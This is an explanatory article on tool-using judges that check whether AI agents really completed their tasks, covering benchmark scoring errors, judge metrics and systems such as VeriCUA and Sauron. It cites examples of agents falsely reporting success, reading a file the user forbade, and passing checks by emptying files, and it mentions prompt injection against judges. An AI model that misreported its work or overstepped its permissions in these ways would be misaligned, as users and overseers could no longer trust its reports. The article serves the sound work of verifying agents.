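# Tool-using judges that inspect the workspaces and trajectories of AI agents

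## What is a tool-using judge, and why is reading the transcript not enough?

A tool-using judge is a language model that gathers its own evidence before deciding whether another AI system completed its task. It may open files, run code, query a database, click through an application or search the recording of the run. The system it judges is an agent, which is a language model that works in several steps using tools such as a shell (a command line), a code editor or a graphical desktop. Developers need verdicts on agents' runs to compare agents on benchmarks and to train them, since the usual training methods make successful runs more likely and failed runs less likely. Human reviewers can supply these verdicts, but they are slow and expensive. Most research papers call a tool-using judge an "Agent-as-a-Judge".

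Suppose a user asks an agent to remove the duplicate rows from `customers.csv` and save the result. The agent finds an old clean-up script in the folder and runs it. The script prints "60 duplicates removed, file saved", and the agent tells the user that the file is now clean. But the script wrote its output to a temporary directory, so `customers.csv` still holds all 60 duplicates.

The trajectory is the record of the agent's commands, their output, and its closing message in this run. The workspace is the folder the agent worked in and left behind, including the data file and the script. Environment state is broader, covering everything the run could have changed, including files elsewhere on the machine, database records, application settings and sent messages. Here the whole trajectory suggests success, but the environment state shows that the run failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals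 for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a booking agent that ends its run with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A run can look right in every frame and still fail. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes three such runs. In one, the agent enters the correct formula in a spreadsheet but closes the window before saving. In the other two, an image edit never reaches the target file and a browser bookmark fails to persist. Sometimes the deciding fact never appears on screen. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges for computer-use agents, examined 33 desktop runs of this sort. In one, the question was whether the agent had disabled a presentation setting, but the recording did not show the options menu that contained the answer.

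### Three ways to grade the same run

A scripted check is a fixed program written before the run. For the customer file, it might open `customers.csv`, count the duplicates, find 60 and fail the run. That verdict is correct, costs almost nothing to run and comes out the same every time. But whoever writes the check has to foresee what a good result would look like. This check would fail an agent that saved a clean copy as `customers_clean.csv`, even though the instruction arguably allows that. If it only counts duplicates, it would also pass an agent that emptied the file, since an empty file has none.

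Real benchmarks have the same problem. According to Anthropic, an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found tests that assumed a file path that the task never mentioned. On a flight-booking problem in another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected answer, but the evaluation marked it as a failure.

A transcript judge, usually called LLM-as-a-Judge in the literature, is a language model that gives its verdict in one request, from the text or images it is given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the supplied context and ŷ is the verdict. The judge cannot use anything outside x and C. In the customer-file case, x contains the script's printed message and the agent's report, and a pass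 is the reasonable verdict on that evidence. A more capable model would have the same evidence, so it might distrust the message but could not count the rows.

Whether the transcript judge can detect the error therefore depends on what the agent recorded. If the agent had printed the row count of `customers.csv` at the end, the same judge could have caught the error. The transcript also records actions that the final state may not reveal. If the user had forbidden the agent to open a salary file, and the agent read it without changing anything, a program that inspects the folder afterwards may find no trace, but the transcript would contain the command. A transcript judge can also accept an answer in unexpected wording, which a string comparison cannot.

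The tool-using judge reads the task, opens `customers.csv`, counts the duplicates and fails the run. If there is a clean copy under another name, it can find the copy and decide whether that satisfies the request. But it may not make the right check. It may accept the agent's closing message without opening the file, or count only identical rows when the user also meant one customer under two spellings. Its verdict can change from one attempt to the next. Because it runs after the agent has finished, it can inspect only what still exists. Wang and colleagues point out that inspecting the environment alters it, and that replaying the agent's actions may not restore the state in which the agent left it.

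### How often scripts and judges go wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of scripted checks among these sources in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They checked whether 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures really were failures. In 16 of them (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the checker had rejected it. Another 7 runs (4.7%) were on broken tasks that no agent could have completed. In total, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Five more runs left too little evidence to tell.

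The faults follow from how each benchmark checks its tasks. WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, compares answers partly by matching strings. It wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, including one in which the agent had correctly listed the five posts requested. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, inspects the final state of a virtual machine. Its checkers missed valid alternative solutions in 8 of 57 runs, and one of its tasks asked for the battery percentage of a machine that had no battery data. In AssistantBench, which uses the open web, dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls broke 5 of 23 runs. WorkArena looks up specific records in a business application, and the audit found no wrong verdict in its 24 runs. These samples are small, so the ranking of the benchmarks means little. Still, the WorkArena result shows that a script can be very hard to beat when success depends on a few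 fields in a database.

The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how often scripts pass bad work. That is the more dangerous error if the verdicts are used to train an agent.

The study by Dong and colleagues does contain evidence about model judges, because its labels came partly from two of them, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, which read the full recordings with screenshots. The two agreed on whether the failure verdict was sound in 92.7% of runs. When the screenshots were removed, one model changed 12 of its answers and detected 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14. The other changed 13 and detected 6 instead of 10. A model judge can therefore miss a success just because part of the record was removed.

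The models agreed less with people. Two groups of human reviewers labelled 104 of the runs, and each pairing of a human group with a model agreed on 76% to 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was only 0.19 to 0.32 for these pairings, compared with 0.59 between the two human groups. The 104 runs deliberately included every case where the models had disagreed with each other on the verdict or diagnosis, so agreement was lower than it would be on an ordinary sample. The other 46 of the final 150 labels come from the two models alone.

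### Searching the record and inspecting the environment

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, described a judge with tools in *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (September 2024). One test task asks Devin to build a dashboard of live charts from a data feed. An evaluator agent with a browser, a shell and a code editor then logs in to the dashboard and looks at the charts. It also runs commands on the machine to confirm that Prometheus, the program that should collect the data, is collecting it. Cognition preferred ordinary tests wherever they sufficed, but Prometheus could be installed in several legitimate ways, and a fixed script would have had to anticipate all of them.

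Researchers at Meta and KAUST, a Saudi university, introduced the name five weeks later in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They built a judge for coding agents, with one component that opened files in the workspace and another that pulled relevant passages out of the trajectory. They reported that it matched human reviewers far better than a transcript judge did, and acknowledged in a footnote that the Cognition post had very similar ideas.

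Those two components do different jobs, though much of the later literature puts them under one label. A judge that searches the recorded run has tools, but it can find only what the agent's session captured. In the customer-file case, it would find the same false message however many times it searched the trajectory. Search is useful when a run is too long to read in one go, or when the question is what the agent did along the way. A judge that inspects the environment can obtain a fact that nobody recorded, such as the number of duplicates in the file now. Only inspecting the environment removes the limit that x and C place on a transcript judge.

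The label "Agent-as-a-Judge" covers more than tool-using judges. The definition that You and colleagues adopt includes any judge that performs an explicit check and uses the result, so a panel of models criticising one another's reasoning can qualify without opening any files. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) likewise presents model debates and tool-equipped judges as stages of one development. A claim that "Agent-as-a-Judge" is accurate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the judge could access.

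The approach spread from coding to web and desktop work. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite three projects from 2025 (Mind2Web 2, GAIA2 and RealDevWorld) as signs of the growing role of agentic verifiers. In February 2026, *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* extended WebJudge, which picks out the key screenshots of a web run, with a comparison of the computer's state before and after. According to the paper, web tasks often need only a check of visible effects, such as an applied filter, while desktop tasks depend on the internal state of files and programs. AJ-Bench followed in April as a test of the judges themselves. For its desktop, file and database tasks, Shi and colleagues replay the agent's actions to rebuild the state it left, then let the judge explore that state.

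By the autumn, at least one training pipeline included a judge with both abilities. The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) retrieves saved records of the run and can also enter the original workspace through a shell, browser or graphical interface. To grade a PDF export, for instance, it checks that the file exists, then opens it and compares the contents with the source.

### Measuring a judge

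Researchers score a judge against reference labels, which come from human reviewers or from a script they trust. Two errors are possible. False acceptance means that the judge passes a run that failed; false rejection means that it fails a run that succeeded. (The "evaluator false negatives" in the audit of benchmarks are false rejections by a script.)

Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeeded, and a judge passes 15 of the 20 successes and 8 of the 80 failures. The table compares this judge with two that give verdicts without looking at any evidence.

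| Measure | Calculation | Example judge | Always "fail" | Always "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | correct verdicts ÷ all runs | 87% | 80% | 20% |
| False acceptance rate | failed runs passed ÷ all failed runs | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | successes rejected ÷ all successes | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Precision | successes passed ÷ all runs passed | 65% | undefined | 20% |
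| Recall | successes passed ÷ all successes | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of accuracy on successes and on failures | 82.5% | 50% | 50% |

The agreement rate is the most common headline figure, but it is easy to misread when most of the labels are "fail". Here, a judge that always answers "fail" would agree with 80% of the labels, so the example judge's 87% is only seven points better. Zhuge and colleagues gave the same warning about their own data. Their transcript judge reached 84% agreement on one coding agent, but human reviewers had found that the agent met only 22% of its requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 78%.

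F1 has the opposite weakness, because it can reward a judge that passes every run. If a share p of the runs succeeded, "always pass" has a recall of 1, because it misses no success, and a precision of p, because only that share of its passes are correct. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1+p), which is 0.33 when p is 0.2, 0.67 when p is 0.5, and 0.89 when p is 0.8. Shi and colleagues use F1 as their main measure on file and database tasks, where they kept a rough balance of successes and failures, so their scores should be compared with a baseline of about 0.67, not zero. F1 also depends on which class it is computed for. If it were computed for failures instead of successes, "always fail" in the table would score 0.89. Balanced accuracy avoids both problems, because a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50% whatever the share of successes.

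Totals can also mislead, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. In the example, 20 runs succeeded and the judge passes 23, a difference of three points, but it is wrong about 13 runs. Yu mistakenly relies on totals when he reports that the 2024 judge differed from the human majority only 0.3% of the time. That figure is the difference between two totals for one coding agent. On individual requirements, the judge and the human consensus differed in nearly 10% of cases.

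All these measures depend on the reference labels being correct. If scripts supplied the 80 failure labels in the table, and wrongly rejected good work as often as Dong and colleagues found, about nine of the 80 would actually be successes. A perfect judge would pass those nine, but they would count as false acceptances, giving it a measured agreement rate of 91% and a precision of 69%.

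## How does the judge collect evidence and reach a verdict?

A tool-using judge works in a loop. It chooses a check, receives the result, adds the result to its notes, and repeats until it can decide or runs out of budget. You and colleagues write the loop in four lines:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t)

o_t = Ω(a_t)

s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

ŷ = g(s_T)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the customer-file case |
|---|---|---|
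| t | the number of the current step | 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| s_t | the judge's notes at step t; s_0 holds the material under evaluation and any context supplied at the start | the request, the agent's closing message, and results so far |
| a_t | the check the judge chooses | count the duplicate rows in `customers.csv` |
| π | the policy, or rule for choosing the next check from the notes | the judge model and its instructions |
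| Ω | the execution of the check | the shell runs the count |
| o_t | the result that comes back | 60 |
| u | the update that adds the check and its result to the notes | "the file still has 60 duplicates" |
| T | the step at which checking ends | all requirements settled, or budget spent |
| g | the rule that turns the final notes into a verdict | fail if any requirement is unmet |
| ŷ | the verdict | fail |

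The "~" means the judge draws its check from a probability distribution, so it may choose a different check on another attempt. If T is 0, the judge makes no checks and decides from s_0 alone, as a transcript judge does.

### Fixed, planned and revised checks

The policy π can give the judge a lot of freedom or none. In the most rigid design, a developer sets the sequence of checks in advance and the judge follows it for every task. For file-editing tasks, it might always open the file named in the request and compare it with the original. Other judges read the task first and write a plan for that case. If the user asked the agent to save the result, the plan might include a search for new files. EvalPlanner, which You and colleagues review, writes its whole plan before it starts scoring.

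A judge can also revise its checks as results come in. After finding 60 duplicates in a file that the agent called clean, it might open the clean-up script to find out why. You et al. point out that one judge can combine all these forms of control, for example by running a few compulsory checks and then following up on anything odd. The stopping point T can be fixed in advance or depend on what the judge has found.

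Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, argue for letting the judge revise its checks as it works. They built a judge called Gandalf and tested it on investment-banking work, where a single task can produce a spreadsheet and a slide deck. They reason that two requirements of the same general kind may need different files, different tools and a different order of checks, so a judge cannot tell from a requirement's wording how to verify it. This is plausible, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of letting the judge choose its checks. They compare Gandalf with whole systems that differ from it in several ways, and all their ablations (tests that switch off one component at a time) leave the free choice of checks in place. A judge that chooses its own checks may also skip the decisive one, which a fixed sequence would have run every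 time.

### The customer file, step by step

Suppose `customers.csv` began with 1,060 rows, of which 1,000 were distinct. The judge first splits the request into a rubric, a list of separate requirements: the file should contain no duplicate rows, it should still contain every distinct row of the original, and its columns should be unchanged. The last two are only implicit in the request, but without them an agent could pass by emptying the file.

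The judge lists the folder and finds `customers.csv` and the clean-up script, but no clean copy under another name. It counts 1,060 rows in the file, 1,000 of them distinct. It then compares the file with a copy saved before the run and finds the two identical.

That is enough to decide the verdict, but it doesn't explain why the script reported success. To check whether something restored the old file after the agent cleaned it, the judge reruns the script in a copy of the environment. The script prints the same message, leaves `customers.csv` with 1,060 rows and writes a file of 1,000 rows to the temporary directory. So the error is in the script.

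The copy has to include more than the folder. The script writes to a temporary directory elsewhere on the machine, so rerunning it from a copied folder could destroy evidence by overwriting the file that the agent's run left there. Copying the whole machine avoids this.

| Requirement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No duplicate rows | 1,060 rows, 1,000 distinct; no clean copy in the folder | Unmet |
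| All distinct rows kept | File identical to the copy saved before the run | Met |
| Columns unchanged | Same comparison | Met |

A record like this lets a reviewer check the verdict without repeating the investigation, provided that the evidence supports what the judge wrote. Sauron, the judge in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), checks that support in a separate step. Each claim must cite the place that supports it, such as a database field, a spreadsheet cell or an event in the trajectory. The software opens that place itself and compares exact values in code. It sends claims that need interpretation to a second model call, which receives only the claim and the cited passage. If a claim fails, the software returns it to the investigating model with a reason.

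In an example from Sanayei and colleagues, an agent was asked to update a household budget report. The saved report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data retrieved during the run gave $1,832.48. Sauron, the judge, can mark the total as wrong only after confirming both figures at their sources. When the researchers turned off this check in a test on 860 requirements, F1 for unmet requirements fell by 0.03 from 0.96. The drop was small, so most of the judge's claims were presumably correct before checking.

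A judge needs to be more careful when claiming that something is absent. Sauron limits each tool response to 24,000 characters, so a search of a shortened response can miss text that was cut. To establish that an agent never called a certain tool, Sauron therefore checks every recorded tool call.

### VeriCUA

Sun and colleagues built VeriCUA to judge agents that operate desktops, phones and websites. It starts after the agent stops. It can inspect the machine the agent used when it runs online, but has only a recording when it runs offline.

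VeriCUA explores before it writes its rubric because the task instruction may not specify details such as where an application keeps its notes. Online, it looks up the relevant applications, directories and database layouts. Offline, it reviews the recorded steps and screenshots. It then drafts several rubrics and merges them into one, marking each requirement as hard (the task fails without it) or soft (an additional check). Its instructions forbid adding conditions that the user didn't set. If it finds a notes directory, it can look there for the note, but a note saved elsewhere can still count.

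The instructions also require quantities to match exactly. In one run, the user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported the task done. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store and failed the run, while both judges it was compared with passed the run.

VeriCUA draws on three views of the task's state. The first is the recorded trajectory, which contains the agent's actions, its reasoning and the screenshots it received. VeriCUA can search the action log, enlarge part of a screenshot or extract its text. The second is the current screen, which VeriCUA inspects through a new screenshot or a structured list of the interface's elements. The third is persisted state, which consists of files, databases and stored settings that VeriCUA reads with code. Each view can provide evidence that the others lack. For example, an unsaved edit appears in the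 log and on the screen but not in the file.

Online, the model writes its checks as small plans. Each plan lists read-only calls and a test to apply to their results. The test can be a line of Python or a question for another model call. VeriCUA prompts the model for two plans per hard requirement, aimed at different sources where possible. It chooses further checks based on what remains unresolved.

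Fixed rules then limit what each finding can prove. The harness labels every result by its source and rejects any finding that cites a check the judge never ran. The agent's closing message counts only as an assertion, as does a screenshot taken before the action whose effect is in question. Assertions can prompt further checks, but they cannot establish that a requirement is met. Online, one direct reading of persisted state is enough for MET, while UNMET needs two refutations from separate checks. Offline, VeriCUA reviews the recording up to three times, looking for support and then for refutations, and MET requires support from every completed pass. Anything else remains UNKNOWN.

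VeriCUA judges a run successful if every hard requirement is MET and failed if any is UNMET. If some are UNKNOWN and none is UNMET, it abstains online. Offline, it uses the verdict from a single model request made before exploration began. This fallback decided 23% of the recorded WebArena runs.

#### Reported accuracy

The online tests used AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld and ScienceBoard (scientific software). Each benchmark's own scripts supplied the reference labels, and all the judges ran on Gemini 3 Flash. VeriCUA's overall accuracy counts an abstention as "fail". The row for a judge that always answers "fail" follows from the agents' success rates.

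| Accuracy | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fail" | 55% | 56% | 76% |
| Final-screenshot judge | 78.4% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| Model-written script | 82.4% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| VeriCUA | 90.5% | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| VeriCUA, decided runs only | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| Share of runs VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |

On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA was the only one of the three judges that did meaningfully better than failing every run. It passed 5.4% of the failed runs, compared with 24.8% for the screenshot judge and 21.7% for the script. On OSWorld, it passed 28 failed runs (13.9%), about half the rate of either alternative. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of those 28 false acceptances to errors in OSWorld's own scripts.

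The baselines were fairly weak, though. The screenshot judge had only the instruction and the last screen, and had to answer in one word. The model that wrote the script had full access to the device but did not get the results of VeriCUA's initial exploration. The comparison therefore supports the combination of exploration, rubric and evidence rules, but doesn't show how much each part contributes.

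The offline results are less clear. VeriCUA was more accurate than three other judges on all five sets of recordings, beating the best of them by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points, but Sun and colleagues had simplified two of those judges. A different single-request judge, running on the same model, did about as well as VeriCUA on the full OSReward set of 1,019 human-labelled runs. Its accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 87.2% for VeriCUA, and its balanced accuracy was higher (88.2% to 86.3%). VeriCUA's advantage was on the 284 hardest runs, where its accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for the single-request judge. Even there, the gap in balanced accuracy was only three percentage points. A recording contains a fixed amount of evidence, and a single request seems to be enough to judge most runs.

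#### Ablations

The clearest ablation removed VeriCUA's code tools on AndroidWorld. VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of the runs with screen tools alone and on 82% with both screen and code tools. In each setting, it marked three failed runs as successful. Every additional correct verdict in the paired comparison relied on a file or an application's stored data, so code access mostly helped VeriCUA decide cases that it could not decide from the screen.

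Adding accessibility trees (text descriptions of the elements on a page) to the screenshots had a similar effect on WebArena, where VeriCUA resolved 75% of runs instead of 33%. Accuracy stayed at 80.0% because the fallback verdict had been about as accurate on the runs VeriCUA couldn't resolve from screenshots alone.

Sun and colleagues also combined several passes over a harder set of AndroidWorld runs. The best single pass agreed with the reference labels 79.1% of the time, and three ordinary passes together reached 80.9%. Adding a fourth pass that could inspect images helped more than repeating passes with the same tools, raising agreement to 87.0%.

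### Live machines, snapshots and replays

A judge needs to inspect the environment as the agent left it. The most direct source is the live machine, where programs are still running and services still answer queries. But the machine keeps changing as background jobs finish and login sessions expire, and the judge's own checks can change it too. For example, opening an unread email may mark it as read, and then nobody can tell whether the agent had opened it. VeriCUA reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen.

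Gandalf runs inside the agent's environment, so it can open files in their original formats and use the software already installed there. It starts only when the agent has finished. Dücker and colleagues give it a temporary copy of the workspace and a separate user account with restricted permissions, and its tools cannot modify the agent's work or the environment's data.

A snapshot saves the state of a whole machine so that a judge can load it later. Sun and colleagues use snapshots on AndroidWorld, where loading one takes about fifteen seconds and every pass starts from the same state. They also record the applications' storage before the run, because without that record the judge cannot tell which videos are new. A snapshot doesn't include anything outside the machine, such as an email in someone else's inbox. It may also be taken too late. The AndroidWorld snapshots were taken after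 the benchmark's own script had run, so they would include any changes that script made.

Some systems save a description of the state instead of a working copy. Archipelago, one of the judges that Dücker and colleagues tested, lists the files that changed and extracts the text of changed documents. This can lose spreadsheet formulas, page layout and links between files. On the banking tasks, Archipelago made errors on 10.3% of requirements, close to Gandalf's 9.2%. On personal-assistant tasks, where success could depend on whether a message was sent or an appointment created, Archipelago's error rate was 21.8% and Gandalf's was 5.3%. One would expect this pattern if the exported description omitted the effects of the agent's tools, but the systems also differ in other ways and the personal-assistant data are not public.

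If nobody saved the final state, a judge may be able to rebuild it by repeating the agent's actions in the original environment, as Shi and colleagues do in AJ-Bench. This works only if the actions have the same effects the second time. A website may return a different page, or a pop-up may move a button so that the recorded click lands on something else. Every later action then starts from the wrong state. Shi and colleagues kept only the desktop tasks whose final state was the same on repeated runs.

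*Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a way to detect and repair such failures. The system replays the recorded tool calls in order, and a model scores how closely each new result matches the recorded one, from 0 to 1. Other agents then fix the missing files or faulty settings that caused low scores, and the replay starts again. But this check can miss errors that don't change the outputs. In the customer-file case, the script would print "60 duplicates removed" for any file with 60 duplicates, even if the reconstructed file listed the wrong customers.

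The judge should not be able to change the original evidence, whatever its source. VeriCUA accepts only a fixed list of read commands and rejects arguments that could run other commands. It also compares a digital fingerprint of the inspected files before and after the checks. Some checks, such as rerunning a script, need to write files, so Sauron runs its analysis code in a scratch copy. Even in a copy, rerunning a script that sends emails could send them again unless the copy is also cut off from the network. You et al. list unintended side effects among the risks of giving judges tools, along with prompt injection, where text in the inspected material acts as instructions to the judge.

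### From separate requirements to one score

The judge now has a status for each requirement, and developers often need a single number. Let m_i be 1 if requirement i is met and 0 if it is not. The strict rule multiplies them:

y = m_1 × m_2 × … × m_n

One unmet requirement makes the result 0. VeriCUA applies this rule to its hard requirements, and Shi and colleagues use it for their file and database tasks. The alternative is a weighted share, where w_i is the importance of requirement i:

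S = (w_1m_1 + … + w_nm_n) ÷ (w_1 + … + w_n)

With equal weights, the agent in the customer-file case would score two thirds, because it preserved the rows and the columns. An agent that did nothing would get the same score. A weighted share therefore makes sense only if the weights reflect what the user wanted. Weighted scoring is more useful for large tasks that have some value even when incomplete, such as the banking tasks, whose rubrics each have 67 to 128 weighted requirements.

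The strict rule also compounds the judge's errors. If a judge recognises a met requirement 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass a fully successful run with five requirements 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and one with ten requirements 60% of the time. Sun and colleagues did find that VeriCUA recognised fewer successes as the number of hard requirements rose. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since one misread file can affect several requirements.

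### "Could not be determined" is not "failed"

A requirement is unmet when the judge has evidence against it. If the judge could not open a file or the recording ended too soon, the work may still meet the requirement. VeriCUA marks such cases UNKNOWN. Sauron does not allow abstention, so it counts a requirement it cannot decide as unmet, but it attaches a marker for missing evidence and a note for human reviewers. The score alone does not distinguish these cases from requirements that the judge has evidence against.

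Counting abstentions as "fail" can have a large effect on reported accuracy. The percentages for AndroidWorld correspond to 74 runs. VeriCUA abstained on 13 of them, of which nine had failed and four had succeeded, so counting abstentions as "fail" added nine correct verdicts and four false rejections. The version without code tools abstained on 41 runs, and 28 of the 57 verdicts counted as correct were abstentions on runs that had failed. On OSWorld, by the same arithmetic, about half of the runs on which VeriCUA abstained had succeeded.

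Accuracy on decided runs alone has the opposite problem, because a judge can raise it by abstaining on every difficult run. You et al. recommend reporting this accuracy alongside the share of runs decided. With both figures, a developer can choose to accept the judge's verdicts and send the undecided runs to a person.

Offline, the distinction also helps separate well-supported failures from mere impressions. On the full OSReward set, VeriCUA's initial single-request verdict was "fail" for 625 runs, and 84% of those verdicts matched the human labels. The later exploration also reached a decided "fail" for 179 of those runs, and 93% of these verdicts matched the labels.

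## How closely do its verdicts match those of human reviewers?

In the first study to measure this, a tool-using judge agreed with a panel of three human experts about as often as the individual experts did, but less often than the experts' majority vote did. Later results vary widely, and in one study the judge's agreement with people ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the project. Some of the studies don't report how often the human reviewers agreed with each other, which makes their figures hard to interpret.

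### The DevAI tasks and the expert panel

Zhuge and colleagues tested their 2024 judge on DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-development tasks they wrote for the purpose. Each task is a short request, which they broke into separate requirements, 365 in total. One task asks for a program that recognises emotions in speech. Its seven requirements include loading a named dataset, saving the recognition accuracy to a text file, and providing a local web service where users can upload audio. Some requirements depend on others. For example, the program needs a trained model before it can save its accuracy.

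Three open-source coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands) attempted every task, running on GPT-4o with up to 30 minutes per task. The agents were weak by current standards. According to the experts, MetaGPT met 22% of the requirements, GPT-Pilot 45% and OpenHands 43%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one whole task, and MetaGPT completed none.

The three experts, who all co-wrote the paper, first graded the work separately. They had discussed basic standards but had few instructions, because Zhuge and colleagues wanted to capture the variation that ordinary reviewers would show. Each pair disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. The three then debated their disagreements until they agreed on a label for each requirement, which became the reference label.

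The experts' notes explain some of the disagreement. One ran the code where possible and passed a requirement only if the code did what was required. Another judged the code by reading it, without running it, and held the agents to the literal wording of the requirements. The third relied on the code, the saved files and the trajectory, and saw no need to run the code to decide whether an agent had finished successfully.

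### A judge that reads code but doesn't run it

The judge originally had eight parts. Zhuge and colleagues added them one at a time, measured the judge's agreement with the human reviewers' consensus on OpenHands' work, and dropped the parts that lowered agreement.

| Part added | What it does | Agreement after adding it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | decides whether the evidence shows that a requirement is met | 65.0% | Yes |
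| Graph | maps the project's files, modules and dependencies | 76.0% | Yes |
| Read | opens files in 33 formats, including images and video | 82.2% | Yes |
| Locate | picks out the files that a requirement refers to | 90.4% | Yes |
| Search | looks for relevant snippets of code | 86.1% | No |
| Retrieve | extracts relevant steps from the trajectory | 90.2% | Yes |
| Planning | chooses the judge's next actions | 88.5% | No |
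| Memory | stores the judge's earlier verdicts | 88.0% | No |

None of the judge's eight parts runs code. For the speech task, the judge could read the web service's source code but could not start the service and upload a recording. The whole rise from 65% to 90% therefore comes from finding and opening the right files. The study did not measure what a judge gains by running the program.

Retrieval made no real difference on OpenHands, but Zhuge and colleagues kept it because it helped with the other two agents. Search may have failed because there was so little code to search. The agents saved an average of 11 to 273 lines per task, and all of it usually fitted into one model request. Search could matter more in a large codebase.

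Zhuge and colleagues suggest that planning hurt because unstable plans led the judge to collect inconsistent evidence. They suspect that memory spread errors from one requirement to the next. For example, if the judge had already passed the data-loading step, it might too readily pass the training step that depended on it. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is thin. The percentages correspond to 366 verdicts (one more than the stated number of requirements), so the versions with planning and memory matched the consensus on only six and eight fewer verdicts, respectively, than the version with retrieval. A judge's answers can vary by that much from one attempt to the next. The researchers also chose the judge's parts using the same tasks as in their main results, so those results are probably slightly optimistic.

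### Agreement with the consensus

The table compares the judges and the experts with the consensus. The first row is for a judge that rejects everything, and its values follow from the share of requirements each agent met.

| Agreement with the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unmet" | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Transcript judge, without trajectory | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
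| Transcript judge, with trajectory | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Tool-using judge, without trajectory | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Tool-using judge, with trajectory | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Individual experts | 83.3–92.6% | 76.2–91.0% | 78.1–89.9% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

(The paper's running text gives 92.07% as a result for OpenHands, but its results table shows that the figure belongs to MetaGPT.)

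With the trajectory, the tool-using judge beat all three experts on OpenHands, tied with the second-best on MetaGPT, and beat only one on GPT-Pilot. Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the judge could be more useful than an average lone reviewer. That holds for all three agents when the judge has the trajectory, but without it the judge falls about a point short of the average expert on two of them. The average is also fairly easy to match, because one expert differed from the consensus on 17% to 24% of the requirements. The experts' majority vote was better than the judge in every case.

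The transcript judge's 84.2% on MetaGPT looks close to the tool-using judge's 88.5%, but both scores consist mostly of correct rejections. The published figures are enough to separate the two kinds of error. If a judge passes J of N requirements, the experts pass H, and they agree on A, then the number that both passed is:

(A + J + H − N) ÷ 2

Without the trajectory, the transcript judge passed 71 of MetaGPT's 366 requirements and the experts passed 81. Their verdicts agreed on 308 requirements, including 47 that both passed. The transcript judge therefore passed 58% of the requirements the experts passed and rejected 92% of those they rejected. For the tool-using judge, these figures were 81% and 91%. Its balanced accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than the transcript judge's (86% versus 75%), while its agreement rate was four points higher.

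On OpenHands, the transcript judge recognised only 27 of the 157 met requirements. Its agreement rate of 60.4% is barely better than it would get by rejecting everything, and its balanced accuracy is 55%. Its agreement rate on MetaGPT was 84%, but only part of the difference arises because MetaGPT met fewer requirements. If MetaGPT had met as many as OpenHands, and the judge's error rates on MetaGPT had stayed the same, the agreement rate would still have been 77%. The rest of the drop comes from the judge recognising a much smaller share of OpenHands' successes.

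### What can a consensus prove?

Zhuge and colleagues don't claim that their consensus is the truth. During the debate, experts corrected some mistakes when a colleague pointed to evidence they had missed. But the debate could not correct a mistake that all three shared, or settle what an ambiguous requirement meant.

For the requirement to save a trained model, two of the experts wrote that they would accept any model file that was not empty. An agent could satisfy this rule with a file that nobody can load, and a judge that checks only for a file in the right place would agree with the experts. The judge also does not run programs, so if one looked correct but crashed when started, the judge and the two experts who worked mostly by reading might all pass it. The consensus would then be right only if the third expert had run the program and persuaded the others. High agreement shows that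 the judge applies the panel's standards, but it does not necessarily show that the software works.

The experts on the panel co-wrote the study, and the team modelled the judge on the way people evaluated the work. An outside panel might have interpreted the requirements differently and agreed with the judge less.

Some instructions have no single correct interpretation. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a table through one restaurant website, but the agent uses another. They assume that most users care mainly about getting the table, so they designed their judge to accept the change unless the user insisted on the site. A reviewer could reasonably disagree. On a task like this, the agreement rate partly measures whether the judge and the reviewer made the same assumption about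 the user.

#### Why a judge can match the panel better than its members match each other

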